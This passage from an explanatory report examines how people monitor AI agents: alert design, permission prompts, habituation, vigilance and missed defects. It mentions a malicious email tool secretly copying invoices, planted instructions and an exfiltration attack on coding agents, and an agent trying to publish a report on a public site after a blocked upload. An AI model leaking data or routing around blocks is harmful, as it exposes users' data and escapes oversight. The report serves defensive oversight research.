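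The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to errors that were easier to spot. The participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan can still contain a badly executed step, just as an email tool can follow every expected step and also add an extra recipient.

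The third study, with 12 new participants, compared the original trace with a redesigned view that linked a specification to the relevant steps. A green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross showed whether each requirement was met, unknown or contradicted. Every participant judged four answers with each view, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Original view | Redesigned view | Effect size (95% interval) |
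|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time, when the participant found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence, when the participant missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

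Participants found errors about 15% faster with the redesigned view, but their accuracy hardly changed. The accuracy figures correspond to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the original view and 37 with the redesigned one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each view, so the small gain came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the original view.

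The change in participants' confidence was more worrying. With the original view, participants who accepted an answer were more confident when it was right (an average of 5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64). With the redesigned view, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so lower confidence was no longer a sign that they had missed an error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick.

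Twelve participants are enough to find common problems but too few to measure how common they are. If a problem affects a fifth of users, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 12 will run into it. Three of six people noticed the estimated aquarium price, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The interval for accuracy ranges from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the study doesn't prove that the redesign had no benefit. Even the interval for the improvement in speed includes zero.

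The interval for the rise in confidence after missed errors only just excludes zero, and it appears to treat each answer as if it came from a different person. The result is a good reason to measure confidence in a larger study, but not a reliable estimate of the effect. All the participants had experience with agents, and people without it might do worse.

### What to include

A data-flow alert concerns one event rather than a whole task, so it can be much shorter than a trace. It needs six pieces of information:

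1. What changed, in words the operator uses. "New hidden recipient" is better than "recipient policy exception".
2. The old value and the new one. The host already has both from comparing the event with its baseline, and a user may recognise the bookkeeper's address at a glance.
3. Who or what made the change, as far as the software knows. If it doesn't know, "unknown" is more useful than a guess.
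4. Which data the change affects, named as specifically as possible.
5. Whether the action is on hold or has already happened.
6. The safest next step and who can help.

This list goes beyond the four parts that Wogalter and colleagues recommend for warnings in general: a signal word, the hazard, the consequences and instructions. The additions matter because most changed destinations are harmless. Unlike someone reading the label on a bottle of acid, who can take the hazard as given, an operator has to decide whether an unfamiliar address belongs there.

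If a company uses signal words to show priority, "warning" and "caution" would be poor labels for high and medium. According to a review by Wogalter and colleagues, people consistently rank "danger" as the most serious and "notice" as the least, but distinguish less clearly between the other two. The review also favours lists over paragraphs, because readers find information in lists faster.

Suppose the email tool has added a hidden recipient to the invoice, as postmark-mcp did. The company's mail service checks the finished message against the tool call recorded by the host and holds the message. Here is an invented illustration of a poor alert for this event:

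> **Security warning**
>
> An MCP tool has behaved unexpectedly. This may put your data at risk. Do you want to continue?
>
> [OK] [Cancel]

The user can't tell which data is at risk, what the tool did or what would continue. "Cancel" might stop the hidden copy, stop the whole invoice or only close the alert, so being cautious wouldn't help the user decide.

The second illustration, also invented, covers the same event:

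> **Email on hold: the email tool added a hidden recipient**
>
> - **You asked for:** accounts@client.example
> - **The email now goes to:** accounts@client.example and archive@mailstore.example (hidden copy)
> - **New address:** your company has never sent email to archive@mailstore.example
> - **Source of the change:** the email tool or software it uses. The agent's request did not include this address.
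> - **Data:** invoice 2217, with the client's address and your bank details
> - **Status:** on hold. Neither address has received it.
> - **Next step:** unless you know why this address is there, keep the email on hold and call the security desk on extension 400.
>
> [Keep on hold and report] [Send to both addresses]

The headline and buttons contain the most important information, for users who read nothing else. Each button is labeled with its effect, unlike Signal's "Accept". The alert doesn't say that an attack is under way, because the mail service can't determine that. It also leaves out the convenient option of sending the invoice only to the client, because the user would still be relying on a tool that had just done something unexplained.

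If the email has already gone out, the alert should show when it was sent and that both addresses received the invoice. A "Block" button would then be misleading if it only stopped future messages. The safest next step might be to disconnect the tool, report the address and replace any password or key that the message contained.

Nobody has tested either illustration. A company could show operators several versions, some with a stranger's address and some with a legitimate new one, and ask them who would receive what and what each button would do. It should count correct decisions in both cases, because an alert that frightened operators into blocking every email would score well if only blocked emails counted.

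### Where the text should come from

The component that observed the event should supply the facts in the alert. In the example, that is the mail service, which has the list of recipients. The email tool would be a poor source because it caused the change, and postmark-mcp's success message left out the hidden recipient.

The agent is also a poor source, even if it is honest. It receives only what the tool returns, and planted instructions can influence what it writes. Sometimes it is wrong even without an attacker. In the first Magentic-UI study, a participant asked the agent to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it. Only the browser showed that there were two, so reading the whole log would not have revealed the error.

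Cranor recommends checking whether an attacker could imitate, hide or manipulate a security message. Approval dialogs can mislead people when an attacker controls some of their text. The mail service should therefore use a fixed template and fill in only the values it recorded, such as the address, the file name and the time. It should display those values as plain text and limit their length, so that a file called "Approved by security" can't pass for part of the alert. It should also show the full email address, because a sender can attach any display name to it, including the client's.

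The mail service has no record of which version of the tool is installed, so the alert has to get that from the host. It can combine the two records as long as neither comes from the tool under suspicion. A language model could add an explanation for operators who don't know what a blind copy is, but the explanation should appear below the recorded facts and be labeled with its source. The alert's buttons should work the same way whatever the model writes.

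## When to interrupt and when to inform

In the invented alert about invoice 2217, the mail service held the email until the user decided what to do. It could instead have recorded the hidden recipient and sent the email anyway, sent it and told the user, or refused to send it. These four responses to a detected change differ in what happens to the data and in the consequences of a mistake.

| Response | What happens to the data | If the change is harmless | If the change is harmful |
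|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | It leaves | The operator loses nothing | Somebody may find out later |
| Notify | It leaves | The operator loses a moment's attention | The operator may be able to limit the loss |
| Hold for approval | It waits | The work waits too | The data stays unless the operator approves |
| Block by default | It stays | The task fails, or somebody has to override the block | The data stays |

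A user can release a held action with one click, but getting past a block takes more effort. Claude Code has "hard denies" for actions such as sending code or secrets somewhere external. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve these, so a user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A block can also prompt a question to the user. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

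*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) explains that browsers show users an error page they can't bypass when an attack is certain, and a warning they can bypass when the alarm might be false. By the same logic, a company could block transfers to a known malicious address and hold transfers to an unfamiliar one for the user's approval, because the user may know whose address it is.

### The timing rule

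A notification can prevent harm only if the operator's whole response takes less time than the harm:

T(detect) + T(notice) + T(decide) + T(stop) < T(harm)

The time available to respond starts running when the change takes effect. Suppose an agent uploads a five-megabyte contract to the wrong account over a connection that carries 20 megabits a second. The upload takes two seconds. The response takes 17.1 seconds if the software needs a tenth of a second to detect the upload and the operator needs five seconds to notice the message, ten to decide and two to stop the transfer. A faster detector could save at most a tenth of a second. The notification may still help the company clean up afterwards, but only a hold or a block can prevent the loss.

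If the software holds the upload, no data moves, so the operator can take as long to decide as the work can be delayed. The software only has to detect the problem before the first part of the file leaves.

When a tool copies every email, as postmark-mcp did, the loss grows with each message, so there is no single deadline for stopping it. A company that sends 30 emails a day, the middle of Koi's guess, would lose two or three if somebody disconnected the tool within two hours of the first copy, 240 if nobody acted until a public report appeared eight days later, and 630 over three weeks. A notification that led to a two-hour response would therefore prevent more than 99% of the three-week loss, unless the first few emails contained everything of value.

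Harm can also come later than the transfer. If an agent leaks a password, the company may be able to replace it before a thief uses it, so a notification might be fast enough even though the data left in milliseconds.

The most variable factor is how long the operator takes to notice, which can be seconds for someone watching the screen or a whole night for someone who has gone home. Notifications therefore suit slow, repeated losses, and holds suit fast losses that the company can't undo. But a hold protects the data only if the operator considers the question before pressing "Approve".

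### How people answer permission prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement that auto mode would become the default on several plans. Careful users could also produce a rate that high, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if 999 of every 1,000 concerned harmless commands. Anthropic compares the rate with what happens when Claude presents a plan for approval, which users reject 39% of the time. The 39% shows that people will read and refuse when the question concerns the result they want, though it doesn't measure how often they detect danger, since rejecting a plan may only mean preferring another approach.

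Many users have also avoided the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode. Annoyance also affects how people respond to other security messages. Indiana University's *Fear as a complex emotion* (2025) summarises experiments with mobile notifications in which people who felt more irritation than fear were more likely to reject the advice.

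To measure how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and auto mode judged the same commands.

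| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the other counts follow by subtraction. A human reviewer would probably have added little protection. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so commands that were hard for the software were usually hard for people too. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937.

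Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as they worked, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If people who approved quickly also got through more prompts before it appeared, that would explain part of the decline.

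The study had enough testers that the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. A bigger concern is how far the result applies. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and after dozens of harmless prompts in somebody else's test environment they may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. Anthropic also commissioned the study, published it itself and used it to justify a change to its own product. It does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

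The study covered only commands whose danger was clear from their text, so an attentive reviewer could refuse them without private knowledge. Judging a changed destination often requires such knowledge, as with the bookkeeper's new address. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is therefore good evidence against relying on people to catch obviously dangerous commands among routine ones, but much weaker evidence about rare questions that only the user can answer.

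Data from real work supports the same conclusion, though less reliably. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least production-level severity (such as deleting rows from a live database) that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. Anthropic did not randomly assign users to a mode, so people with riskier work or habits may have preferred manual approval.

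The day after Anthropic's announcement, Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He noted that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of the claim about planted instructions, which he considered more important. Anthropic had commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code with 72 scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode, but the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time, on average, when the models ran without permission checks. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to prevent, so the test is better evidence about the models than about auto mode.

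Willison also described an attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. An agent follows a software package's instructions to fetch some files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper sends all the data it can find to the attacker. The command looks like ordinary setup work, much as the tool call in the postmark-mcp case looked like an ordinary email. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which reduces the number of events a person or model has to judge.

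### Why repeated warnings lose their effect

The decline during Anthropic's sessions looks like habituation, a weakening response to a repeated message. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), explain habituation with a theory from neuroscience. When a person first sees a message, the brain forms a model of it and unconsciously compares later messages with that model. If they are similar, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the new message. This is a particular problem for prompts about data flows, because a prompt for the usual recipient and one for a stranger may differ by only one address. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession. When its contents then changed, only 14% recognised the change immediately.

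Brain imaging can detect the decline in attention before it affects what people do. In *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), Anderson, Vance and colleagues measured this decline within a single session. Activity in brain areas that process images fell as warnings repeated, but it fell less when the warnings changed appearance. To find out what happens over a week, Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people's brains for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Half of the 40 warnings always looked the same. The others alternated among four versions: one with a warning symbol, one with a red background, one that shook and one that grew.

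Attention to the warnings fell within each day and from day to day. People's gaze paused at an average of 9.1 points on the screen on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. A night without warnings restored some attention, but not enough to reverse the decline. People habituated more slowly to the varied warnings, but their attention to them didn't recover any better overnight.

Viewing 260 images in a scanner is very different from ordinary computer use, so the researchers also ran a three-week field experiment. Each weekday, students installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app could do. The researchers told students to reject any app with one of four permissions, such as recording from the microphone at any time, and used a quiz to check that they knew which ones. The 102 students in the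 analysis saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day.

| | Risky apps rejected at the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Warnings that varied | 87% | 76% |

The researchers used 16 variations, half of them animated, and switched to a new set of four every four days. Their statistical model implies that the odds of a student rejecting a risky app halved about every 26 warnings with the unchanging design and about every 58 with the varied one. The benefit lasted for all three weeks of the experiment, but the varied warnings were also losing their effect, so variation seems to delay habituation rather than prevent it. If the decline continued in a straight line, the varied warnings would reach 55% after about nine weeks.

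The refusal rate among Anthropic's testers fell at almost the same pace. The drop from 17% to 5% cuts the odds of refusal to about a quarter, and the students' model predicts the same cut after 50 unchanging warnings. This may be a coincidence, since Anthropic's groups are broad and its testers saw their prompts in one session instead of over weeks. Still, both results suggest that the number of messages matters more than their design. An operator reaches the 26th alert in about a week at five a day, but in half a year at one a week, with long rests in between.

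Apart from habituation, the students may have stopped obeying the warnings because none of the risky apps ever did anything bad, which could have led them to conclude that the warnings were false. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that it applied equally to the varied warnings, which still worked better.

Ordinary notifications can make operators less likely to heed a security alert, even one they have never seen. Vance, Eargle and colleagues, in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. Some saw a security warning after the first picture. Others first had to click through 14 messages about their score. These messages made people less attentive to the warning and less likely to heed it, and the effect depended on how closely the messages resembled the warning. To rule out tiredness, the researchers showed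 some people a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. A later version of the work, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports three further experiments, two of them in the field, in which a different appearance or way of responding reduced the effect. An alert about a changed destination should therefore not use the same box and buttons as "task finished" or the routine permission prompt.

### Warnings that people do heed

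Some warnings remain useful despite habituation. Akhawe and Felt collected data on 25.4 million security warnings that Firefox and Chrome users saw during normal browsing, mostly in May and June 2013. They counted how often people ignored the warning and continued to the website.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The website may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The website may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
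| The browser can't confirm the website's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The rates range from 7% to 70%, and five of the six are below a third. False alarms may explain part of the difference. Nearly all warnings about malicious and fake websites were correct, whereas many identity warnings were probably false alarms. People were apparently more willing to stop for the warnings that were usually right.

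The two browsers designed the identity warning differently. Firefox's had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. Akhawe and Felt thought the difference contributed to the gap of 37 percentage points but was probably not the main cause. Chrome also didn't let users bypass the warning on some important websites, including Google and PayPal, so its count left out the cases where people would be most careful. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this could explain up to 15 points of the gap.

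Firefox also remembered an exception by default, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Suppose a user leaves one suspicious website but visits another nine times. That user bypasses one of two warnings (50%) in Firefox, but nine of ten (90%) in Chrome. Repeating the warning inflates the bypass rate and may also make people less attentive. Like Firefox, an AI agent's host could remember that the user has approved the bookkeeper's address, provided that the exception covers only that exact address and the kind of data the user approved.

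Users weren't randomly assigned to the two browsers, so the telemetry can't isolate the effect of the design. The later Chrome experiment by Felt and colleagues isolated it better, and its redesigned page made far more people turn back. The telemetry is useful mainly for showing that people often stop at warnings when they are browsing real websites.

Technical skill did not reliably make people more careful. Linux users clicked through Firefox's warning about fake websites 34.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Yet Linux offers no special protection against giving a password to a fake website. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more willing to take risks. A company therefore shouldn't assume that its developers will handle prompts better than its office staff.

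### Choosing the moment

People also ignore good warnings because they are busy. Even two simple tasks interfere with each other when done together, which psychologists call dual-task interference. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, studied this by asking 24 people in a brain scanner to memorise a seven-digit code and respond to security warnings. Participants responded wrongly to 22.9% of warnings that appeared while they were holding the code in memory, 8.8% of those that appeared after they had recalled it, and 7.4% of those that appeared when they had no other task. A part of the brain involved in retrieving memories was less active during the interruptions, and people with a larger drop in activity tended to have a larger increase in mistakes.

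The researchers then worked with Google engineers on a more realistic test. They paid 856 people to watch a short video, describe it on a website and copy a confirmation code to another page. At one of nine randomly chosen moments, Chrome showed a message offering to remove unwanted software.

| When the message appeared | Share who ignored it |
|---|---|
| While a page was loading | 22.1% |
| While the website processed the video | 24.5% |
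| After the video | 43.8% |
| When the first page opened | 44.8% |
| On moving to another website | 46.3% |
| While moving the mouse to close the window | 74.5% |
| While typing | 77.9% |
| During the video | 79.4% |
| While copying the code | 87.2% |

People responded to the message more often at every moment between tasks or during a wait than at any moment in the middle of a task. Pressing "Dismiss" counted as a response because some people in a pilot had thoughtfully rejected the message as a possible fake. The figures therefore measure whether people dealt with the message, not whether they made the right choice.

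Deferring a notification by a time W adds W to the timing rule, so the notification can prevent harm only if T(detect) + W + T(notice) + T(decide) + T(stop) is less than T(harm). The two-second upload leaves no time to wait, but waiting is often worthwhile for the copied emails. Suppose an operator who ignores the first alert gets another a day later, after 30 more emails have been copied. If the rates from the Chrome test are a rough guide, an alert during typing would lead to an expected loss of about 23 emails. Waiting ten minutes for the operator to finish would lead to an expected loss of 0.2 emails during the wait and about 13 from ignored alerts.

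Stopping the data immediately and postponing only the question is better still. The mail service can hold a suspicious email as soon as it detects the hidden recipient, and ask the user about it when they finish typing. The data is safe during the wait, and the only drawback is that the email goes out later. If the software can't stop the flow, for example because a tool runs on somebody else's machine, a high-priority alert should interrupt at once and repeat until somebody responds. A low-priority alert can wait for the weekly list.

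Working with an agent creates some natural breaks for alerts. A user who has just assigned a task may be waiting for the result, and the agent stops when it finishes or asks for instructions. These moments resemble the ones that did best in the Chrome test, but only if the user is still looking at the window. Someone who has switched to writing a report is in the middle of a task even though the agent is idle. The host should also limit how long it holds an alert, because a busy person may not take a break for hours.

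### Forced delays and typed confirmations

Designers sometimes try to prevent careless approval by slowing it down. They might keep the "Approve" button grey for five seconds or make the operator type the new address. Both make an automatic click harder, but an operator can wait five seconds without reading anything, and someone who wrongly trusts an address can still type it correctly.

The browser data offers little evidence that extra clicks alone stop people from bypassing warnings. Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users bypassed warnings about malicious and fake websites more often than Firefox users, even though it took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. Firefox's identity warning took three clicks, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third, so most had evidently decided by then. These comparisons don't come from a controlled experiment. A delay or a typed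 answer might also work better than another click.

Varying what the operator has to do may help more than adding steps. Vance and colleagues describe a 2007 laboratory study by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón in which a dialog put its buttons in a random order. In risky situations, people ignored this dialog less often than a conventional warning. A typed confirmation could also vary by asking for something specific to each alert, such as the name of the new address's owner, and an operator who can't answer would have a reason to stop.

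The total delay depends almost entirely on how often the extra step appears. The earlier worked example had a million tool calls, 200 new destinations and about four alerts a day. A five-second delay would add up to nearly 1,400 hours a day if it applied to every tool call, 17 minutes if it applied to every new destination, and 20 seconds if it applied only to the alerts. Typing for 20 seconds instead would take four times as long in each case.

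If the delay led operators to refuse an additional 10% of the wrong transfers they saw, which is a guess, it would stop about one more wrong transfer every five days, assuming about two true alerts a day. Operators would wait less than two minutes in total over those five days, so the delay is worthwhile even if its benefit is small and uncertain. Applying the same delay to every routine prompt would give users another reason to turn the prompts off.

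## Attention over long periods and rare events

An agent may run for months without sending anything to the wrong place. Someone has to notice when it does, perhaps an analyst watching a list of connections or a developer reviewing finished work. Attention tends to decline during a long watch, and people are worse at finding things they rarely find. Even a well-designed display can't fully solve these two problems.

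### The decline during a watch

Radar operators in the Second World War became much less likely to detect signals, especially brief ones, the longer they had been on watch, according to MITRE's research review *The Watching*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test, a pointer moved around a blank dial in small, regular steps and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Participants watched for two hours and had to report each double jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more gradually. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

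Researchers still disagree about why detection declines over time. In the standard model, an observer judges how strong the evidence for a signal is and answers "yes" if it exceeds a cutoff. Detection can decline because these judgements become less precise or because the observer raises the cutoff. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, reviews evidence that a higher cutoff explains most of the drop in detections. People seem to adjust to how rare signals are. Judgements lose precision mainly when events come quickly and each takes a lot of mental effort.

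The two main theories of that loss are that watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources, and that the resources remain but drift to other thoughts. Attention can also lapse completely for a moment, so observers have to guess. Since most events are harmless, they increasingly guess that nothing is wrong.

Much of this evidence comes from tasks such as spotting a slightly longer line or a dimmer light. Studies of tasks with numbers and symbols, which are closer to reading addresses, have given inconsistent results. Gyles and colleagues showed people four three-digit numbers every 1.5 seconds and asked them to judge which of two ranges the numbers came from. By the last four minutes, participants' attention lapsed more often and they guessed "yes" less often, but their judgements had become more precise. These changes partly cancelled out, and the overall effect was modest.

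*Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) tested a task closer to network monitoring. For 40 minutes, 24 people watched scrolling columns of internet addresses and port numbers (which identify services on a computer) and pressed a key when a new entry exactly matched one already in the same column. The researchers varied how often the display updated and how many updates contained a match, with six people in each combination.

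| Updates per minute | Updates with a match | Detected, minutes 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 87.5% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| 8 | 20% | 95.8% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 80.2% |
| 16 | 5% | 60.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% | 43.8% |
| 16 | 20% | 77.1% | 77.6% | 76.6% | 77.6% |
| Average | | 80.2% | 81.4% | 79.8% | 69.1% |

On average, detection stayed at about 80% for half an hour and then dropped to 69%. Detection did not decline at all in one of the four groups, but the groups were too small to support strong conclusions about any one of them. In the group in the first row, each person saw only four matches in ten minutes, so the group's decline was from 23 of 24 matches detected to 18. The published standard error implies that one or two people accounted for most of the six misses.

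Update speed had a larger effect than time on task. Participants detected 89% of matches at eight updates a minute but only 66% at sixteen, and people in a pilot couldn't do the task effectively at 24. How rare matches were mattered mostly at the faster speed. Some of the misses may have been slow responses, because participants had only three seconds to press the key.

Sawyer and colleagues acknowledge that software could find these matches instantly. They intended the task to represent a new kind of attack that software can't yet recognise. A company should therefore let software compare addresses with the baseline and leave people to decide whether a new address belongs in it.

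### Why people miss rare targets

Even someone who has just started a watch is more likely to miss a target if targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for tools among other objects in images that resembled luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

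Further experiments by the same group suggested that the cause was a stricter cutoff, which also explains much of the vigilance decrement. People who rarely saw a target became readier to answer "no", so they missed more targets but raised fewer false alarms. Some of the misses may be hasty key presses. When Fleck and Mitroff let participants correct their previous answer, most of the additional misses disappeared. However, Wolfe's group later found that people still missed some kinds of rare targets in luggage-like images even when they could correct themselves.

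Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, found the effect in a simulation of clerical work with sensitive personal information, in which participants handled 300 emails. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and those at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed. At that rate a participant received only three attacks, so the experiment could measure a group's performance but not an individual's. In his doctoral dissertation, Sawyer (2015) had already reported that people were more accurate with frequent targets in simulated driving, cyberattack and battlefield tasks.

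Sawyer and Hancock call one consequence the "prevalence paradox". As software removes more attacks, the operator becomes more likely to miss those that remain. The software can still reduce the total number of misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 emails are attacks and a filter removes 90 of them, leaving about one attack per hundred emails. If Wolfe's miss rates applied, the operator would miss 16 attacks without the filter and three with it. The filter would therefore cut attacks by 90% but misses by only about 81%. A company that assumed the operator would still catch 84% of attacks would expect one or two misses instead of three.

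An attacker could exploit the same effect. Sawyer and colleagues describe generating many network events that trigger the software but that a person can easily dismiss. Real attacks would then make up a smaller share of what the analyst sees. Unlike an alarm flood, this could work even if the analyst had time to check everything. Their experiment did not test such an attack.

When most alerts are false, operators become less likely to recognise the few that are real. This low-prevalence effect adds to the base-rate problem. Checking only new destinations helps with both.

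### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished between compliance and reliance. An operator complies with an alarm by acting when it sounds, and relies on it by doing other work while it is silent, without checking the underlying data.

False alarms should mainly weaken compliance, so the operator responds more slowly to later alerts or ignores them. Misses should mainly weaken reliance. If the alarm fails to report a stranger's address, the operator will start checking the mail log again, which takes time from other work. The psychologists Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens found both patterns when people flew a simulated drone while an imperfect alarm monitored its systems.

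A later experiment by Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley showed that the two effects are not independent. They had 32 students do a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automated aid. An aid that tended to miss problems appeared to affect only reliance, but one that tended to raise false alarms affected both reliance and compliance, and hurt overall performance more. This may be because people notice every false alarm and conclude that the whole aid is unreliable, even when it is silent.

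In these experiments, people could discover the aid's misses because they could see the underlying readings. An operator who never learns about a missed data leak has no reason to rely on the alarm less. With silent events, false alarms may therefore reduce compliance while undiscovered misses leave reliance too high. A company that lowers the alarm's threshold to catch more leaks may not benefit if people stop acting on the alerts. If it raises the threshold, it should tell operators which events no longer produce an alert, so that they know when the absence of an alert is weak evidence that nothing has happened.

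### Security analysts and doctors

Security operations centres, where analysts review alerts for an organisation, have the same problems all year, whereas laboratory participants know that their experiment will soon end. For a 2022 study called *99% False Positives*, Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues at Oxford surveyed 20 practitioners from such centres and interviewed 21. The practitioners said that most alerts had harmless causes. In many cases, the tool had correctly detected what its rule described, but the activity was legitimate. The researchers call these alerts "benign triggers". An alert about the bookkeeper's new address would be one. A more accurate detector of new addresses would still report it, so the analyst needs information about the company, such as who the bookkeeper is.

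The number in the title reflects what practitioners perceived, not a count of alerts, and it doesn't show how many real attacks the analysts missed. The same limitation applies to Splunk's 2025 State of Security survey of about 2,000 security leaders. More than half said they had too many alerts, and more than half said they had too many false ones. Splunk sells software for security teams, so it has an interest in the problem. Its survey is evidence that many teams feel overloaded, but it doesn't show whether overloaded analysts miss more attacks.

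In a 2017 study, Jessica Ancker and colleagues analysed how 112 primary care clinicians responded to reminders and drug alerts in an electronic record system. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder the clinician received during a patient's visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. If the first effect compounds, a reminder that comes with three others is about a third as likely to be accepted as one that comes alone.

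The study found no evidence that workload made clinicians less responsive, or that their response to a newly introduced alert declined over time. This fits better with clinicians ignoring reminders that contained no new information than with general exhaustion. But the study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders may differ from those who trigger one. Rejecting a reminder can also be reasonable, for example when it repeats one about a vaccine the doctor has already discussed with the patient.

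For data flows, this is another reason for the host to remember an operator's answer instead of repeating the alert.

None of these three studies measured how many real problems people missed. To do that, researchers need to know which events were harmful, and the easiest way to know is to plant them.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues did this with a coding agent. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks. The agent wrote a function for each task, and participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples, ask the agent questions, and run a set of automatic checks. They could submit the function only after it passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered basic functionality and didn't guarantee that every requirement was met.

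The experiment had two rounds of three tasks. In each round, one function was correct, one had a defect that made the checks fail, and one had a silent defect that the checks did not detect. The silent defect corresponds to the extra recipient in postmark-mcp, and the passed checks correspond to the "sent successfully" message.

Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). One further task produced no usable result. The resolution rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the average reflects the choice of defects as much as the participants.

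Reviewers usually didn't realize they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to resolve the defect (79%), they gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 that the function met every requirement. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded, so a company can't identify weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

Most participants did check the agent's work. The researchers traced how far each review got:

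| What happened | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The participant did something beyond running the required checks | 65 |
| The participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects without following this sequence, bringing the total to 28. The largest loss came at the second step, where participants in 23 tasks only did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In one task, the function had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would have passed, but one with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero.

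An operator checking an email tool could make the same mistake by sending a test message and confirming only that it arrived.

Participants who resolved a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, and they spent a larger share of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But finding and fixing a defect also takes time, so the experiment doesn't show that making people spend longer would help. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish successful reviews from failed ones. Python beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

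After participants had seen the agent fail visibly, they resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came in the next task. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9.1%). One success by the agent may have been enough to make them less careful again.

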